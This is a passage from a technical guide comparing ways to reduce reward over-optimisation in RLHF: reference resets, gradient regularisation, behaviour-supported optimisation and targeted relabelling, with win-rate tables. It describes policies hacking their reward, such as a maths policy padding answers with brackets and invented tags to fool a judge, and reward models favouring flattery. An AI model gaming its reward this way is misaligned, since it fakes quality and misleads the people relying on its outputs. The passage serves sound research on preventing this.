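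In the main experiments, the gold reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 labelled pairs from the SFT model. It later compared the trained policies' responses with those in the dataset. The table gives the policies' win rates:

| Policy and task | PPO or GRPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
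| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The top row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three stages, so its gain of 10.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The other rows have one seed each, and the gains on chat are small enough to be noise. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as labeller and judge, Pythia 1B's win rate on summaries still rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

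Three stages of the method took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO on the same number of samples. The method's main restriction is that it needs the probability of every training response under the policy that generated it. A developer who downloads a reward model trained on other people's responses usually can't compute these probabilities.

### Moving the reference policy on its own

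An ablation with Pythia 1B separates the parts of the method, although it uses only one seed:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, KL reference moved to the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The run that only moved the reference used the original reward model throughout, yet it achieved 7.9 of the full method's 12.1 points of improvement. The original reward model must therefore still have given useful signal further from the SFT model than the original penalty allowed the policy to go, which means that penalty kept the policy from reaching better responses.

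The remaining 4.2 points could come from retraining the reward model, but one seed isn't enough to establish that when results vary by about 2 or 3 points between seeds. Ackermann and colleagues also didn't try moving the reference and retraining the reward model with equal weights, which would show whether the reweighting itself matters.

No value of $\beta$ that Ackermann and colleagues tried for PPO matched their full method, either at a given $K$ or in the best gold score reached, which suggests that the penalty wasn't simply too strong. Lowering $\beta$ from the 0.05 used in their main experiments to 0.03 did improve PPO's gold score. They didn't tune $\beta$ for their own method, so the comparison didn't favour it.

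This is surprising, because in theory moving the reference is the same as weakening the penalty. If each stage reaches its exact solution, it multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. After $k$ stages with the same reward model,

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference. Three stages at $\beta=0.3$ should therefore end at the same policy as one stage at 0.1.

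Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this prediction using GRPO on the same summarisation task. They moved the reference every 200 updates, a technique known as reference resets, and tuned $\beta$ for both methods with the Pythia models:

| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
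|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, resets worked better than either a weaker constant penalty or one that weakened according to the formula. At similar training scores, a run with resets had a much higher gold score than a run with a weaker penalty. Real training stops before it reaches the exact solution, so the path it takes affects the result.

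The paper's explanation is that the reward model becomes more accurate again late in each stage. In a Pythia 1B run, after the training score levelled off, the policy gradient shrank and so did the reward model's loss on pairs of the policy's own responses, as labelled by the gold model. The next stage therefore started from responses that the reward model judged comparatively accurately. So it can help to keep training for a while after the score stops rising, although the extra updates mean that resets take a lot of compute.

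Resets can also do harm because they anchor the policy to its current responses, including any flaws it has just learned. A developer should therefore check accuracy on mixed pairs before each one. The logged $K$ returns to zero at every reset, so the developer has to log the distance from the original SFT model separately to know how far the policy has drifted.

### Steering towards flatter regions

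Resets reduce the policy gradient indirectly. Gradient regularisation, the main proposal of the 2026 paper, does so directly and can replace the KL penalty. It maximises

$$J(\pi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\pi)\rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the policy's average score, $\nabla J$ is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. A large gradient means that a small change to the policy would change its score a lot. The extra term steers training towards flatter regions, where small changes matter less.

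Flatness is linked to accuracy by the assumption that similar responses have similar true quality. If adding a stray bracket raises a score by 3 points, the reward model is probably wrong about one of the two versions. Suppose that a share $p$ of the policy's pairs consists of two similar responses whose scores differ by more than $a$, although their true rewards can differ by at most $b$. The reward model's average loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

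$$2\,p\,\big(\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)\big)^2$$

With $p=0.1$, $a=3$ and $b=0.2$, the excess is at least 0.032.

The proof that a flat region contains few such pairs assumes continuous responses with normally distributed noise, so it only motivates the claim for text. Flatness also doesn't protect against an error that affects every response in the region equally. If the reward model adds 4 points to every response in a confident style, the policy can settle in a region where all its responses are overrated and the score is flat.

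The method computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes a second gradient on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients gives the correction. In the paper's maths experiments, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

On AlpacaFarm, a set of chatbot instructions, GPT-4.1 nano labelled the training pairs and judged the final policies against the dataset's own responses. The paper tuned the strength of each method and stopped each run early, according to its win rate during training:

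| Training | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation leads the KL penalty by under 2 points, except on the 3B model. It beat the KL penalty by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points in three runs of the whole 1.5B pipeline with different seeds. In the run with the most accurate reward model, reference resets did best, at 42.4% compared with 40.2% for gradient regularisation.

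The difference was larger when a language model judged answers to school maths problems. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to raise its score from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge by adding brackets and invented tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The policy's true accuracy was 20.7% without a penalty, 24.2% with a KL penalty and 41.0% with gradient regularisation. Neither penalty was tuned for this task, so a better $\beta$ might narrow the gap.

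Gradient regularisation did less well on summaries. In the paper's ablations with Pythia 1B, the method's best win rate was 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for a tuned KL penalty and 78.1% for resets. These results come from single runs that may have differed in length, but they are a reason not to treat gradient regularisation as a general replacement for the penalty.

In one of the paper's runs, with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, strong gradient regularisation lowered the reward model's loss on the policy's own pairs below its value before training. Neither the KL penalty nor resets did this. The result with gradient regularisation shows that drift need not make a reward model worse, if training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model ranks accurately.

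### Keeping responses within the reward model's data

A developer who has the reward model's training data can keep the policy close to that data rather than to the reference policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, called behaviour-supported policy optimisation. The reward model has a second output that learns to predict the next token of the responses in the preference data. A token is "supported" if this output gives it a probability above zero, although an implementation needs a small cut-off because a language model never gives exactly zero. A response is unsupported if any of its tokens is unsupported.

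The method sets the target for PPO's value network to the lowest possible value when the latest token is unsupported. Other targets follow the usual rule, so the policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens but isn't penalized for making a supported response much more common. A KL penalty penalizes the policy both for moving toward unsupported tokens and for making supported responses much more common.

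Dai and colleagues tested whether a reward model is more accurate on supported responses. They collected responses throughout RLHF training and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its ordinary test set, but on 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common during training, so some of this gap may reflect other changes in the later responses.

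Their main experiment trained Alpaca-7B against three reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, each fitted to 30,000 pairs labelled by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Most of the alternatives, which included a KL penalty and reward model ensembles, eventually lowered the gold score. The behaviour-supported policies kept improving and reached the highest gold scores. In a comparison with several KL coefficients, they were still improving at values of $K$ where the penalised policies had begun to overoptimise.

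This agrees with the reference-reset results. The responses that a reward model can score accurately don't form a neat region around the reference policy, so limiting distance from that policy is a crude way to keep the trained policy's responses among them.

The method can't correct the reward model's mistakes within the training data's range. The reward model was still wrong on about a quarter of the supported pairs, and flattery is fully supported if the preference data contains many flattering openings. Dai and colleagues also warn that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response, so the method doesn't solve prompt shift.

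### Labelling current responses

Collecting new labels is the most direct remedy for drift, and it works even when the reward model's training data is unavailable. The developer samples pairs of responses from the current policy, has people label them, retrains the reward model and continues training the policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as the usual defence against reward hacking, but an expensive one, since each round needs more labels and another training run.

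In the 2026 gradient regularisation paper, the reward model for the 3B policy was trained on 43,008 pairs, and those for the smaller policies needed twice as many to be accurate enough for reinforcement learning. Labelling 43,008 pairs by hand would take about 1,430 hours at two minutes each. Updating an existing reward model may take far fewer labels than training one from scratch.

Some of the new pairs should be mixed pairs, because only they can correct overrating that applies equally to all the policy's responses. The developer should also keep some pairs out of training to measure the new accuracy. The developer can then use the policy that wrote the new responses as the KL reference.

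Automatic labels are cheaper but can produce a worse policy. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that samples ten responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. People don't necessarily prefer the most common answer, however. On summaries with Pythia 1B, the method's win rate was 57.1%, below PPO's 62.9%, and its results varied by 9.7 points between seeds.

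### When a small KL is enough to reach an error

If the developer has identified a flaw that training would amplify, a small set of targeted pairs may be enough to correct it. For example, if the reward model favours answers that open with a compliment, each pair would contain the same answer with and without the compliment, labelled so that the compliment earns no credit. After retraining the reward model, the developer can score both versions again to check whether the compliment still raises the score.

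Raising $\beta$ is a poor substitute. If a compliment adds 0.4 points to the reward and appears in 5% of reference responses, keeping it below 10% under the exact solution requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.54. That is more than ten times the 0.05 used in many runs, and a $\beta$ that large would slow every useful change too. Under a chi-squared penalty, the policy shifts less in response to such small advantages. An ensemble of reward models also helps if its members disagree about the flaw.

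Unidentified errors are harder, because labels on typical responses seldom reach them. If a bad kind of response makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's output, 1,000 labels will include about one example. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling to choose more useful responses to label before the main run. They assume that both the true reward and the corrected reward lie within a set distance of the current one, and consider the best policy for every reward function in that range. The chance of labelling a response is proportional to the highest probability that any of these policies gives it:

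$$\rho^*(y)\propto\max_{f}\,\pi_f(y)$$

where $\pi_f$ is the best policy for the reward function $f$. They prove that this choice minimises the largest possible density ratio between those policies and the labelled responses. The labels therefore cover the places where optimisation might take the policy after the correction.

In envelope sampling, the developer trains a trial policy against the current reward model, samples from it, and keeps rare responses more often than common ones. By the paper's formula, the acceptance rates are almost equal when every response has a probability far below $e^{-S/\beta}$, where $S$ is the allowed range of corrections to the score. With $S=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, this threshold is about two in a billion. Most long responses are far less likely than that, so for them envelope sampling amounts to labelling the trial policy's own responses.

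A simplified example in the paper shows how many labels this could save. Suppose 1,000 bad outputs together make up 0.1% of the starting model's output, and each label corrects only the exact output labelled. About 20,000 envelope samples would correct all of them with 95% confidence. With samples from the starting model, about 165 would remain uncorrected on average even after 1.8 million labels. The saving should be smaller for a real reward model, which can learn from one bad response to recognise others like it.

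Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested the idea on clinical notes and on a task designed to reward flattery. Correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with samples from the starting model did not. The method assumes that the judge is already close to the truth, which developers usually can't verify, and training the trial policy adds a run before the main one.

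### Choosing a change

Any of these changes alters the reward model, the policy's path or both, so the developer has to measure accuracy again afterwards.

| What the checks found | Change to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy on reference pairs | Apply a strong reward model's recipe to the run's SFT model | A new reward model, and labels for uncovered prompts |
| Quality stops improving, but accuracy on mixed pairs is still good | Move the KL reference to the latest policy | More policy updates |
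| Accuracy falls with drift, and the SFT model wrote the training pairs | Retrain in stages with reweighted pairs | About 19% more time in Ackermann and colleagues' runs |
| Accuracy falls on responses unlike the reward model's data | Behaviour-supported policy optimisation | Access to that data, and a reward model with a second output |
| Small changes to a response cause large changes in score | Gradient regularisation | A second gradient per update, and tuning |
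| Accuracy falls and the training data is unavailable | Label current and mixed pairs | New labels and retraining each round |
| A known flaw is reachable at small $K$ | Label pairs that differ only in the flaw | A small set of labels and retraining |
| Rare errors are likely but unidentified | Label responses from a trial policy | A trial run and expert labels |
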